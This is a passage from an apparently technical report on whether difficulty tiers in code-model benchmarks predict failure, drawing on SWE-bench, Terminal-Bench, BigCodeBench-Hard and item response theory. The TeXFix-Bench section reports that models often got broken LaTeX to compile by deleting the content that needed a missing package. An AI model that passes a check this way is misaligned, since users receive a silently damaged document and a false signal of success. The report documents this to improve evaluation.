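None of the 37 models that Wang and colleagues tested did better on a harder tier than on an easier one, so the labels put the problems in a sensible order. But the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o was 33 points on the easy tier, 56 on the medium and only 9 on the hard. For these models, the medium tier separated strong from weak much better than the hard tier, where almost all of them failed.

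The programming language also affects scores. Contest problems have strict time limits, and Python programs run more slowly than C++ programs. Across the whole benchmark, o4-mini solved 33% of the problems in Python and 46% in C++, so some of the failures in the table may come from programs that ran too slowly.

### Time estimates in SWE-bench Verified

In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which OpenAI selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, three developers estimated how long the fix would take to work out and write. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), the difficulty label is the majority choice, or the middle one if all three disagree.

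Of the 500 problems, only 42 have estimates of one to four hours, and only three have longer ones. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) reports that 22% of the 1,699 reviewed problems, or about 377, had estimates above an hour. OpenAI removed every problem in which any of the three reviewers found a serious fault, then kept as many of the remaining long problems as possible. Only 45 of the long problems, or 12%, were left, while about 37% of the shorter problems passed the same review.

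Problems that take longer may have more faults, or they may just give reviewers more to object to. Either way, the result differs from BIRD, where errors did not seem heavily concentrated in the tier its designers labelled hardest.

The estimates are also unreliable as measures of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that four randomly chosen problems estimated to take under 15 minutes took people 32.9 minutes on average. Those people did not know the projects, so they probably spent some of that time learning the code. The average is rough because it covers only four problems.

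A detailed description can raise or lower a time estimate. Annotators for *SWE-bench Multimodal* tended to give lower estimates when the problem description was more detailed. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), by contrast, which uses similar time classes for several programming languages, problems with higher estimates tended to have longer descriptions. A long description can mean there is more to do, or it can save the programmer some work.

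### How well the estimates match model failures

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard breaks down results by time class for 88 combinations of model and agent program. The table shows six models that used the same simple agent program.

| Model | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min–1 hour (261) | 1–4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
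| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 81% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% |

The time estimates predict failure well for most models. In 84 of the 88 entries, the success rate was lower on problems estimated to take one to four hours than on those estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour. The four exceptions are all among the eleven highest-scoring entries. The top time class is too small to use because it has only three problems, so each one changes the success rate by 33 percentage points.

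On harder problems, the gap between two models widens for some pairs and narrows for others. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 grows from 8 points in the first class to 16 in the second and 24 in the third. GPT-5's lead over GPT OSS 120B shrinks from 38 points to 37 and then 12.

The difficulty labels no longer help distinguish the strongest models. On problems labeled as taking one to four hours, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Claude Opus 5 by 10 points, but this is a lead of only four problems, and the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125.

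These high scores are also weak evidence of how well models would do on new problems. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's later audit found faulty. It may have done so partly by remembering the original fixes. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning models had probably seen its problems during training.

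### Authors' ratings in Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists 4 as easy, 55 as medium and 30 as hard. Each task's author chose its difficulty label.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, compared these ratings with the average pass rates of 15 leaderboard entries. The correlation was −0.46, where −1 would mean that pass rates always fell as the ratings rose. The ratings were therefore useful but far from exact. In three other sets of terminal tasks, language models wrote the tasks, and the same process generated the difficulty labels. Those labels hardly predicted failure, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11.

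Huang and colleagues also tested two possible reasons why terminal tasks are hard. One is the amount of work, measured in lines of the reference solution. The other is depth, the number of times an agent has to read the computer's output before it can decide what to do next. To estimate depth, they told agents how many turns they had and found the smallest limit at which an agent still succeeded. An agent can issue many commands in one turn, so a task can involve a lot of work and still have a depth of one.

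They divided 105 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a similar benchmark into four groups, by whether each task was high or low in work and in depth. Tasks high in both had clearly lower pass rates than the rest, while tasks high in only one were no harder than tasks low in both. Counting lines of code alone would therefore have been a poor way to pick the hard tasks.

TeXpert's requests all have a depth of one, because the model writes the whole document without seeing any output, so the harder tiers add work but not depth. The Hard tier is still not easy, because a model that cannot compile its code cannot correct its mistakes.

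*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends starting from what a human expert would find hard, then testing models to see whether that judgement holds. Tasks expected to be hard often turn out to be easy, and vice versa. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns against defining hard tasks simply as those that models fail, because a designer can make any task hard by leaving its instructions ambiguous. It also criticises tasks that string together many small deliverables, because the chances of failure can compound and make the whole task hard even if no single part is. TeXpert's sample Hard request combines deliverables in this way.

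A hard tier based on human labels can still contain faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repairs, of which 19 were hard, 7 medium and 2 easy. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose more than most agents' scores, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Buchanan and colleagues explain that making hard tasks solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves them. The faults had therefore made the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was.

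### The three filters behind BigCodeBench-Hard

BigCodeBench's designers used both counts and model failures to choose their hard subset. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) describes how they first looked for tasks that resemble real programmers' questions. They used a language model that measures text similarity to compare all 1,140 tasks with 10.4 million questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. This matched 626 tasks to at least one question.

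They then kept only the tasks that met three conditions:

1. The task requires more than two software libraries.
2. The reference solution is longer than 426 tokens, the average for the whole benchmark.
3. Fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard had solved the task.

This left 148 tasks. The first two conditions are count rules, but the third depends on which models were on the leaderboard.

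The designers checked the result against a private coding leaderboard run by Scale AI. Four leading models ranked in the same order on both. This is encouraging, but four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The match is also little evidence about the rest of the leaderboard.

### How selecting on failure lowers scores

A subset made of failed tasks is unfair to the models whose failures helped to choose it. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and three equally good models, A, B and C. Each model always solves 400 of the tasks, never solves 200, and has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the other 400, so all three score about 60%.

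The designers keep the tasks that fewer than half of the three models solved, meaning one or none. This keeps all 200 impossible tasks and about 200 of the 400 coin-toss tasks (50 that no model solved and 150 that exactly one solved). Model A solved 50 of those 150, so it passes 50 of the 400 tasks in the subset.

| Model | All 1,000 tasks | Hard subset of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, original results | 60% | 12.5% |
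| A, second attempt | 60% | 25% |
| D, equally good but not used in the filter | 60% | 25% |

Model D has the same ability as A but scores twice as high on the subset. If A is run again, its score also doubles, although the model has not changed. The filter removed many tasks that A had solved by good luck and kept those it had failed by bad luck, and A's luck on the second run is average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

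Filtering with more models reduces the penalty. With 96 models, the number on the BigCodeBench leaderboard when the subset was announced, the same calculation gives about 22% for A and 24% for D. But this assumes that the models' mistakes are independent. If many of them make the same mistakes on the same tasks, the filter will select those tasks, and any later model that makes those mistakes will also score badly.

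Repeated attempts also make it less likely that a problem is labelled hard by chance. For AutoCodeBench, Chou and colleagues labelled a problem hard only if one model failed all ten attempts at it. A problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving on each attempt would be labelled hard only once in 1,024 cases.

The score will not rise if the model gives the same answers again. BigCodeBench-Hard's instructions use greedy decoding, which mostly prevents answers from changing between runs, so the penalty usually stays until something else changes, such as the prompt or the model version. After an upgrade in June 2024, DeepSeek-V2-Chat's score with the subset's detailed prompts rose from 15.5% to 32.4%. If the old version helped choose the tasks, a small part of that rise could be regression to the mean. Because the filter used so many models, most of the rise probably reflects real improvement.

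Selecting tasks that models failed also makes the gaps between models look larger. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues used model failures and an expert review to choose a hard subset of 51 tasks. OpenAI's Astra solved 46 of them and Google's Gemini solved 30, a gap of 31 points. The two models tied on the other 591 tasks, so over the whole benchmark the same 16-task lead is a gap of only 2.5 points. The larger figure describes only the tasks on which at least some models had trouble. If Gemini's own failures helped to choose those tasks, the comparison is also biased against it.

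### Why Llama beat Claude on the hard subset

The six models that Sharifloo and colleagues tested ranked very differently on BigCodeBench-Hard and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style problems. The table shows how many tasks each model failed.

| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard (148 tasks) | LiveCodeBench (175 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 101 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 102 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 107 | 76 |
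| GPT-4o | 107 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 109 | 54 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 114 | 110 |

Claude had the fewest failures on LiveCodeBench but the second most on BigCodeBench-Hard, where Llama did best. There are four possible explanations.

Llama's lead on BigCodeBench-Hard is only eight tasks, which could be due to chance. Sharifloo and colleagues report how many models failed each task. Those counts imply that Llama solved between 13 and 24 tasks that Claude failed, and Claude solved between 5 and 16 that Llama failed. The exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.10 and 0.27, so Llama may not be better on such tasks. But chance cannot explain why Claude's 26-point lead on LiveCodeBench disappeared. Even allowing for chance, Claude's true lead on tasks like those in BigCodeBench-Hard is unlikely to be more than about 3 points.

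Both models came out after the designers had chosen the subset, so neither model's chance failures could have affected the choice. GPT-4o was already on the leaderboard, but it failed no more tasks than the newer DeepSeek-V3. Selection could still have had an indirect effect if older models shared Claude's tendencies and tasks were kept because those models failed them.

Many BigCodeBench-Hard prompts leave out details that the tests require, such as the column names of an output file. Sharifloo and colleagues used the shortened prompts, which probably made this worse. Llama often did better on such tasks because it followed the prompt literally, while the stronger models added assumptions.

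LiveCodeBench mostly requires algorithms, while BigCodeBench-Hard requires using several libraries and producing exact output. Claude could therefore do much better than another model on the first and no better on the second.

Task faults and different skills probably explain most of the reversal, and noise probably explains the exact order. The first two are hard to separate, but rerunning the 148 tasks with complete prompts would help. If Claude then moved ahead, missing details would be the more likely cause.

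### The tasks that every model failed

All six models failed 114 of the 865 tasks in the study's four benchmarks. Of these, 76 are in BigCodeBench-Hard, 35 in LiveCodeBench, 2 in MBPP (a set of basic Python problems) and 1 in HumanEval. All six models solved another 14 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, so their results differed on only 58 of its 148 tasks.

Sharifloo and colleagues read the failed code and found four kinds of mistake. Some tasks had more than one.

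| Mistake | BigCodeBench-Hard (76 tasks) | LiveCodeBench (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the task as a different, familiar problem | 24 | 20 |
| A flawed or incomplete algorithm | 35 | 31 |
| Wrong output format | 32 | 10 |
| Missing an unusual case | 27 | 1 |

Most of the LiveCodeBench failures involved the algorithm. Failures caused by format errors and unusual cases were much more common in BigCodeBench-Hard. One task required converting the files in a folder, and every model's program missed the files in subfolders.

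They also checked whether complicated solutions explain the failures, using measures such as the length of the reference solution, the number of branches and the number of function calls. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often on tasks with more complex solutions, and a single measure explained up to 32% of the variation in failure rates. On HumanEval and MBPP, complexity explained almost none of the variation.

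The result for BigCodeBench-Hard is less clear. Solution length and nesting depth each explained about 14–15% of the variation, which Sharifloo and colleagues report as not statistically significant. A relationship that strong across 148 separate tasks would normally be highly significant, so the calculation may have used grouped data. The subset's filter also weakens the relationship, because it removed every short solution and so left less variation in length.

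Because each model had only one attempt, all of them may have failed a task that some could solve on another try. If six models each have a 10% chance of solving a task, there is a 53% chance that all six fail. Some tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 terminal tasks that no agent had legitimately solved. Only 78 passed basic checks, such as whether the task author's own solution worked.

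### From artificial faults to real documents

A benchmark result is most useful if it also holds for the work that people actually do. Venkateshmurthy (2026), in *TeXFix-Bench*, tested this for LaTeX by asking models to repair documents that no longer compiled. The faults came from three sources:

- simple patterns, such as deleting a brace or misspelling a command
- a more varied generator, based on a study of 168 real errors
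- real errors that people had made, mostly from a question-and-answer site about LaTeX.

DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted all three kinds.

| Source of the fault | Documents | Compiled after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 391 | 90.5% |
| Generator based on real errors | 391 | 81.3% |
| Real errors | 88 | 67.0% |

The success rate is about 24 points lower on real errors than on the simplest artificial ones. Part of the drop comes from the mix of errors. The model fixed all 14 real cases involving mathematical delimiters or unbalanced braces, but only 3 of 8 with text-encoding faults, which the generator cannot produce. Venkateshmurthy treats the 88 documents as a case study, not a representative sample.

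Grok 4.3's lead over Codestral also grew, from 10 more repaired documents on the simple patterns to 23 more on the generated faults, out of 391 each time. The study tested only DeepSeek V4 Pro on the real errors, so it cannot show whether that lead would grow further in practice.

Venkateshmurthy's difficulty tiers, based on the kind of fault, predicted failure only weakly. The answers that seven models returned compiled 86.0% of the time in the first tier, 84.6% in the second and 76.1% in the third. For documents in Markdown, a simpler format, the tier meant to be hardest was the easiest.

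Compiling is also a weak test of a repair. When the fault was a deleted package, 77.8% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's repairs compiled, but only 5.6% restored the original file exactly. These percentages could come from as few as 18 cases. An exact match is too strict a test, because a different package can sometimes do the same job, but the model often got a document to compile by deleting the text or code that needed the package. Across all faults and models, between 13.6% and 18.5% of the compiling repairs that had readable text noticeably changed the document's content, and a benchmark that checks only whether LaTeX compiles would count these as successes.

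Passing a benchmark's tests is also not enough to show that an ordinary software project would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected many of the fixes.

Time limits can also make results harder to transfer. In the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program than with another, but Buchanan and colleagues found that most of this gap disappeared when they allowed 32 times as long. A user who can wait would see much less difference between the two programs than the leaderboard shows.

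### Whether old tiers still separate new models

Researchers were still using BigCodeBench-Hard in 2026. *Conv-to-Bench* uses it as a reference standard for checking a new benchmark. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) uses all 148 tasks but does not compare models on them, because the grading environment differed between models. It proposes rerunning every model with the same library versions, time limits and grader. The same caution applies to comparing a new score with the 2024 leaderboard, since a library update alone can make a correct program fail.

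TeXpert's published scores come from models that are now about two years old, so they don't show whether its Hard tier is still hard for current models. Scores on hard problems can rise quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 26% of the problems rated as taking one to four hours. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 98% of them, although contamination may account for some of the rise.

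If current models made similar progress on TeXpert, its Hard tier could become too easy instead of too hard. Two models that passed 38 and 40 of the 40 requests would be about as hard to tell apart as the three that passed none in the original tests, because a difference of two requests would give a p-value of 0.5.

An old tier that no longer ranks the leading models can still separate smaller or cheaper ones. On the same SWE-bench Verified problems, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 69%, GPT-5.4 Nano 33% and Laguna XS.2 17%.

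Some designers replace tasks once models have mastered them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed such tasks, repaired others and adjusted the time and memory limits. Snorkel AI lists the benchmark's top three models at 60.9% to 64.8%, which leaves room for improvement. But removing easy tasks lowers every model's score and widens gaps in percentage points, even if no model has changed. Scores from different versions are comparable only on the tasks that stayed the same.

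## Estimating task difficulty separately from model ability

A model's success rate depends on both its ability and the difficulty of the tasks. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that separates the two. Psychologists developed it for exams, and the SAT, a US college admissions test, uses it. From a record of who answered which questions correctly, it estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. For a code benchmark, the test-takers are language models and the questions are tasks.

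### The simplest model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a model passes a task as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the chances unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero point, often the average ability.

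Suppose one model has an ability of 0.5 and another has −0.5, so they are one unit apart.

| Task | Difficulty | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −3.5 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| Easy | −2 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 10.7 |
| Middling | 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| Hard | 2 | 18.2% | 7.6% | 10.7 |
| Very hard | 3.5 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |

The gap rises from about 3 points to 24 and falls back to 3, although neither model's ability changes. Both models score close to 100% on very easy tasks and close to zero on very hard ones, which leaves little room for a gap.

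Log-odds remove this effect. The odds of success are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. Taking the logarithm, also called the logit, turns the Rasch model into a subtraction:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

When two models attempt the same task, *b* cancels out of the difference between their log-odds. The models in the table are one unit apart in log-odds on all five tasks.

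### Gaps that change only in percentage points

Real results sometimes follow this pattern closely. In *Assessing Programming Task Difficulty for Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same 164 tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and wrote prompts for each task at three levels of detail.

| Detail in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama 7B | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
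|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.0% | 35.7% | 26.3 | 1.08 |
| Medium | 72.8% | 47.0% | 25.7 | 1.10 |
| High | 84.9% | 65.4% | 19.4 | 1.09 |

Measured in log-odds, extra detail helped both models equally. The weaker model gained more percentage points, but the gap narrowed only because GPT-3.5 was nearing the maximum score.

A ceiling can also explain the PerfArena results, where gpt-6-astra's lead over gpt-5.4-mini grew from 1 point on Easy problems to 6 on Medium and 26 on Hard. The Hard lead is 3.6 in log-odds. Since gpt-5.4-mini scored 99% on Easy and 94% on Medium, the same log-odds lead on those tiers would put gpt-6-astra at 99.97% and 99.8%, matching the observed gaps of 1 and 6 points. The widening gap is therefore no evidence that the smaller model falls further behind on harder problems.

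When scores are near zero, the gap between two models can shrink in percentage points without shrinking in log-odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4o on OJBench by 33 percentage points on easy problems, 56 on medium and 9 on hard. In log-odds, the lead was 1.6, 3.2 and 3.6, so GPT-4o did not close the gap on the hard tier. The 3.6 is a rough estimate because GPT-4o's score of 0.3% on that tier amounts to less than one of the 117 problems.

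These calculations assume that all tasks in a tier are equally hard. Fitting the model to individual tasks avoids that assumption. Percentage points are still the better measure for some purposes. For a company that has to repair every failed program, a 24-point gap means more extra repairs than a 3-point gap, even if the difference in ability is the same.

### Tasks that separate models well or badly

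The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A common extension gives each task a discrimination parameter *a*:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

For the two models above, a task of medium difficulty produces a gap of 46 points if *a* = 2, but only 12 if *a* = 0.5. If *a* is zero, the task provides no information about ability. If it is negative, weaker models do better than stronger ones, which can be a sign of a faulty task.

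Tiers can differ in discrimination as well as difficulty. For example, if one model meets each constraint 98% of the time and another 95%, and the constraints are independent, the gap between their log-odds of meeting every constraint grows from 0.9 with one constraint to 2.7 with eighty.

### TaskEval: many prompts for each task

A benchmark usually has one prompt per task, so its results cannot show whether a task is hard or just badly worded. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *TaskEval*, a later version of the study above, by writing 18 prompts for each task. They used all of HumanEval+ and 200 ClassEval tasks, in which a model has to write one method of a Python class.

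GPT-4 wrote the prompts at three levels of detail:

1. The inputs, the outputs and a brief description of what the function should do.
2. A description of how the function works, without names from the solution.
3. A fuller description that names the solution's variables and helper functions, close to an algorithm in plain English.

Each level had six wordings. Two of the researchers checked that the prompts kept the task's meaning. They removed the examples from the original prompts because some examples give away much more than others.

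Five models then wrote five programs for each prompt, which makes 90 programs per task and model. The share that passed all the tests became the model's score on the task. Because this is a fraction and not a single pass or fail, Tambon and colleagues used a version of item response theory for continuous scores, with ability and difficulty both between 0 and 1. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{-a}}$$

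This is the earlier formula with discrimination, but it uses the log-odds of θ and *b* instead of their raw values. For example, a model with an ability of 0.7 has an expected score of 70% on a task with difficulty 0.3 and discrimination 0.5.

### How many tasks were hard

The first version of the study classified 21% of HumanEval+ tasks and 27% of ClassEval tasks as hard. It measured difficulty without item response theory. Tambon and colleagues scored each program on whether it passed and how closely it resembled a correct program. They averaged these scores, giving the least detailed prompts 62.5% of the weight, and subtracted the average from 1. Tasks with a result above 0.5 were classified as hard.

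The percentages therefore depend on the weights and the cut-off. Tambon and colleagues had no independent measure of difficulty, so they assumed the benchmarks were balanced and chose weights that made the distribution of scores fairly symmetrical and narrow. Fewer tasks would have counted as hard if they had given the detailed prompts more weight. Far fewer would also count as hard with newer models, since four of the five models tested were small open models with about 7 billion parameters.

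### A hard prompt is not always a hard task

A single prompt can make a task look easier than it is. In one *TaskEval* task, the function must return an SQL query that selects people within an age range. All five models passed with the original prompt, but the task's estimated difficulty was 0.75. The original prompt included an example of the exact query, and the new prompts did not.

In the other task, the function has to check whether a list is in ascending order and reject it if any number has "more than 1 duplicate". All five models failed with the original prompt, yet the estimated difficulty was only 0.17. Models did better when the prompt said that no number may appear "more than twice".

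The sorting example is more convincing than the SQL one. The SQL task may be hard without an example in the prompt only because the prompt no longer specifies the expected text. If the tests compare the query word for word, a correct query in another form fails. The difficulty of 0.75 would then measure missing information rather than skill at writing SQL.

Such cases were common enough to change which tasks counted as hard. In the first version of the study, Tambon and colleagues also listed the tasks that most of the models failed when given a single prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between this list and the list of hard tasks based on 18 prompts was 0.46 for HumanEval+ and 0.62 for ClassEval.

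Negative discrimination helped find faulty tasks. Tambon and colleagues inspected 12 suspicious tasks and found problems in the prompts of eight. One of these tasks is to write a cosine function that uses an existing helper function. The helper already converts degrees to radians, but the prompt doesn't show its code, so stronger models converted the angle a second time and failed.

Other tasks were not faulty. One required a function that adds a course to a list if the course is not already there. GPT-3.5 added an unrequested check for timetable conflicts, while CodeLlama followed the instructions and passed. Llama's lead over Claude on BigCodeBench-Hard had a similar cause.

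Five models are very few for estimating discrimination, which is in effect a slope fitted through five points. Tambon and colleagues say that some negative discrimination values might disappear with more models. The journal version (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight models.

### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

For *TaskEval*, paid developers also estimated how long 120 of the tasks would take them, with five developers per task. Their estimates agreed only weakly with how difficult the tasks were for the models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval.

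One task was to replace the spaces in a text with underscores, but any run of more than two spaces with a single dash. Developers expected it to take them about five minutes, but its difficulty for the models was 0.96 because they tended to mix up the two rules and produce both underscores and a dash. Developers rated writing an XML file as moderately difficult, though it was among the easiest tasks for the models.

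The developers did not write the programs, so the weak agreement may partly reflect poor estimates. Studies of completion times find a closer relationship. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that difficulty estimated from models' results rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. But the relationship may be loose for individual tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used models' difficulty estimates to predict human times and got a rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean the predictions ordered the tasks perfectly.

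### Easy2Hard-Bench: ratings instead of tiers

Difficulty estimates also allow a continuous scale instead of tiers. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) rates every problem in six datasets from 0 to 1, with a margin of uncertainty for each rating.

The programming dataset has 7,663 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Contestants improve over time, so a single fixed ability would not describe them well. Ding and colleagues used Glicko-2, a rating system for games such as chess, and treated each attempt as a match between the contestant and the problem. A problem's rating falls when a contestant solves it and rises when a contestant fails, with the largest gains coming against strong contestants. The system also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, which shrinks as results accumulate.

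Glicko-2 is closely related to the Rasch model. Both predict the result from the difference between two ratings using the same S-shaped curve, and one Rasch unit equals about 174 points on the usual chess scale.

A problem that asks for the smallest number above *n* divisible by *k* is rated 0.06. Finding the longest substring that occurs at least twice in a text is rated 0.20, and a problem about the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network is rated 0.58. The first and last ratings each have a margin of error of 0.12, so they clearly separate those two problems, but ratings of 0.06 and 0.15 with the same margins could not.

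Ding and colleagues rated the difficulty of school mathematics, science and common-sense questions from three existing datasets by applying item response theory to the results of thousands of language models. They also asked people which of two questions was harder and compared the answers with the ratings. Agreement was highest for mathematics. For the other two datasets, many participants said they could not easily rank the questions.

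With continuous ratings, researchers can plot a model's success against difficulty without choosing cutoffs between tiers. However, the ratings are not comparable between datasets, even if each dataset's ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A chess puzzle rated 0.5 is not necessarily as hard as a programming problem rated 0.5.

### Explaining difficulty with features

An estimated difficulty does not say why a task is hard. To find out, researchers can model difficulty as a sum of the task's features:

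$$b = w_0 + w_1 \times \text{constraints} + w_2 \times \text{length} + w_3 \times \text{packages} + \text{error}$$

The weight *w*₁ is the increase in difficulty from one more constraint when prompt length and the number of packages stay the same. If it is 0.3, each extra constraint multiplies the odds of success by about 0.74, which lowers a 50% chance to 43% and a 95% chance to 93%. The weights *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the increases from each extra character and package. A negative *w*₂ would mean that longer prompts make tasks easier, perhaps because they contain helpful detail. The baseline difficulty is *w*₀, and the error term covers everything the features leave out, such as a rare command.

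The weights cannot be estimated separately if the features always rise together, and TeXpert's tier rules push them to do so. For example, if every constraint adds exactly 40 characters, the data determine only the sum *w*₁ + 40*w*₂, not how much of it comes from each feature.

Features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation is nearly as bad. If constraints and length have a correlation of 0.95, the margin of error on each weight is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A researcher would need about ten times as many tasks to get the same precision.

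### What features can predict

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) uses the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each task in four coding-agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. It then predicts these difficulties from features such as a language model's ratings of how complex the fix is and how much specialist knowledge it needs.

On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure 78.6% of the time when the predictions used only features of the problem description. Adding features of the tests, the solution and the project's code raised this to 84.5%. Counting what is in the prompt therefore misses part of what makes these tasks hard.

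Krsteski and Meyer point out that this measure can make a poor predictor look good, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones on any set of tasks. In their data, a predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still scored 71.5%. They instead checked whether predictions ranked tasks from the same benchmark correctly, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in programming, mathematics and other fields.

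| Features | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Prompt length was almost useless for predicting failure. The length measure included the description of the agent's environment as well as the task, so a benchmark of short prompts might give a different result. The effects of extra requirements and helpful detail may also have cancelled each other out. Even so, sorting a benchmark's tasks into tiers by text length is hard to defend without first checking that length predicts failure on that benchmark.

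Ge and colleagues caution that their results do not show what causes difficulty, and suggest building tasks that differ in only one respect.

### Testing whether constraints hurt one model more

The feature-based model assumes that an extra constraint adds the same difficulty for every model. To test this, researchers can add a term that differs between models:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j - d_i(c_j - \bar{c})$$

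Here *c* is the number of constraints in task *j* and *c̄* is the average across tasks. The new term *d* is how much more each constraint lowers model *i*'s performance than the average model's. If every *d* is close to zero, constraints make tasks harder by about the same amount for every model. A clearly positive *d* means that the model is especially bad at handling many constraints.

This test is easier than estimating the weights in one respect, because the researcher does not need to know why each task is hard. When two models attempt the same tasks, *b* cancels out of the comparison. But if prompts with more constraints are also longer, a model that performs poorly on long text will also have a positive *d*. The researcher then needs a second term for length, and tasks in which length and constraint count vary separately.

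In the SWE-IF results, o4 mini's log-odds of following each instruction fell by 0.05 as the number of instructions rose from one to five, while Kimi K2's fell by 0.40. Such a term would capture this difference, which is about 0.09 in *d* per added instruction.

Researchers should fit the term to results for individual constraints, because using whole-task scores would confuse this effect with compounding. For example, Claude 4 Opus's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on whole tasks grew from 0.57 to 0.93 in log-odds, but compounding explains most of that growth.

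### When the estimates are weak

Difficulty estimates reflect anything that makes models fail, not just the skill a task requires. Krsteski and Meyer say that strict grading, impossible requirements and familiarity from training can all affect them. They compared estimated difficulty with the difficulty predicted from task features for two SWE-bench Verified tasks discussed in OpenAI's audit. The task with missing information was much harder than predicted, and the one with signs of contamination was easier than predicted. Two cases are weak evidence, but the comparison is an easy way to choose tasks for an audit.

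Difficulty estimates also depend on which models are tested. If every model fails a task, the data give only a lower limit on its difficulty, and any exact value comes from the researcher's assumptions. TeXpert tested nine models on 40 Hard requests and recorded 25 passes in total, so at least 15 requests had no passes. The best model passed seven requests, so as many as 33 may have had none.

A single ability scale may also be wrong. In Easy2Hard-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo did better than Claude 3 Opus on simple chess puzzles and worse on complex ones. The Rasch model can't produce that reversal, because it gives the language model with the higher fixed ability a better chance of solving every puzzle. If programming needs several partly separate skills, one number per language model will hide the differences between those skills.

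Even when the model fits, small samples give imprecise results. If the models' abilities are already known, the standard error of one task's difficulty is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)}}$$

where the sum runs over the models. Nine models with a 50% chance each give a standard error of 0.67. With a 7% chance each, close to the average on TeXpert's Hard tier, it is 1.3, so a 95% interval extends about 2.6 units either way. That is the difference between a 50% chance of success and a 93% chance. A standard error of 0.2 would take 100 models, even at the ideal success rate of 50%.

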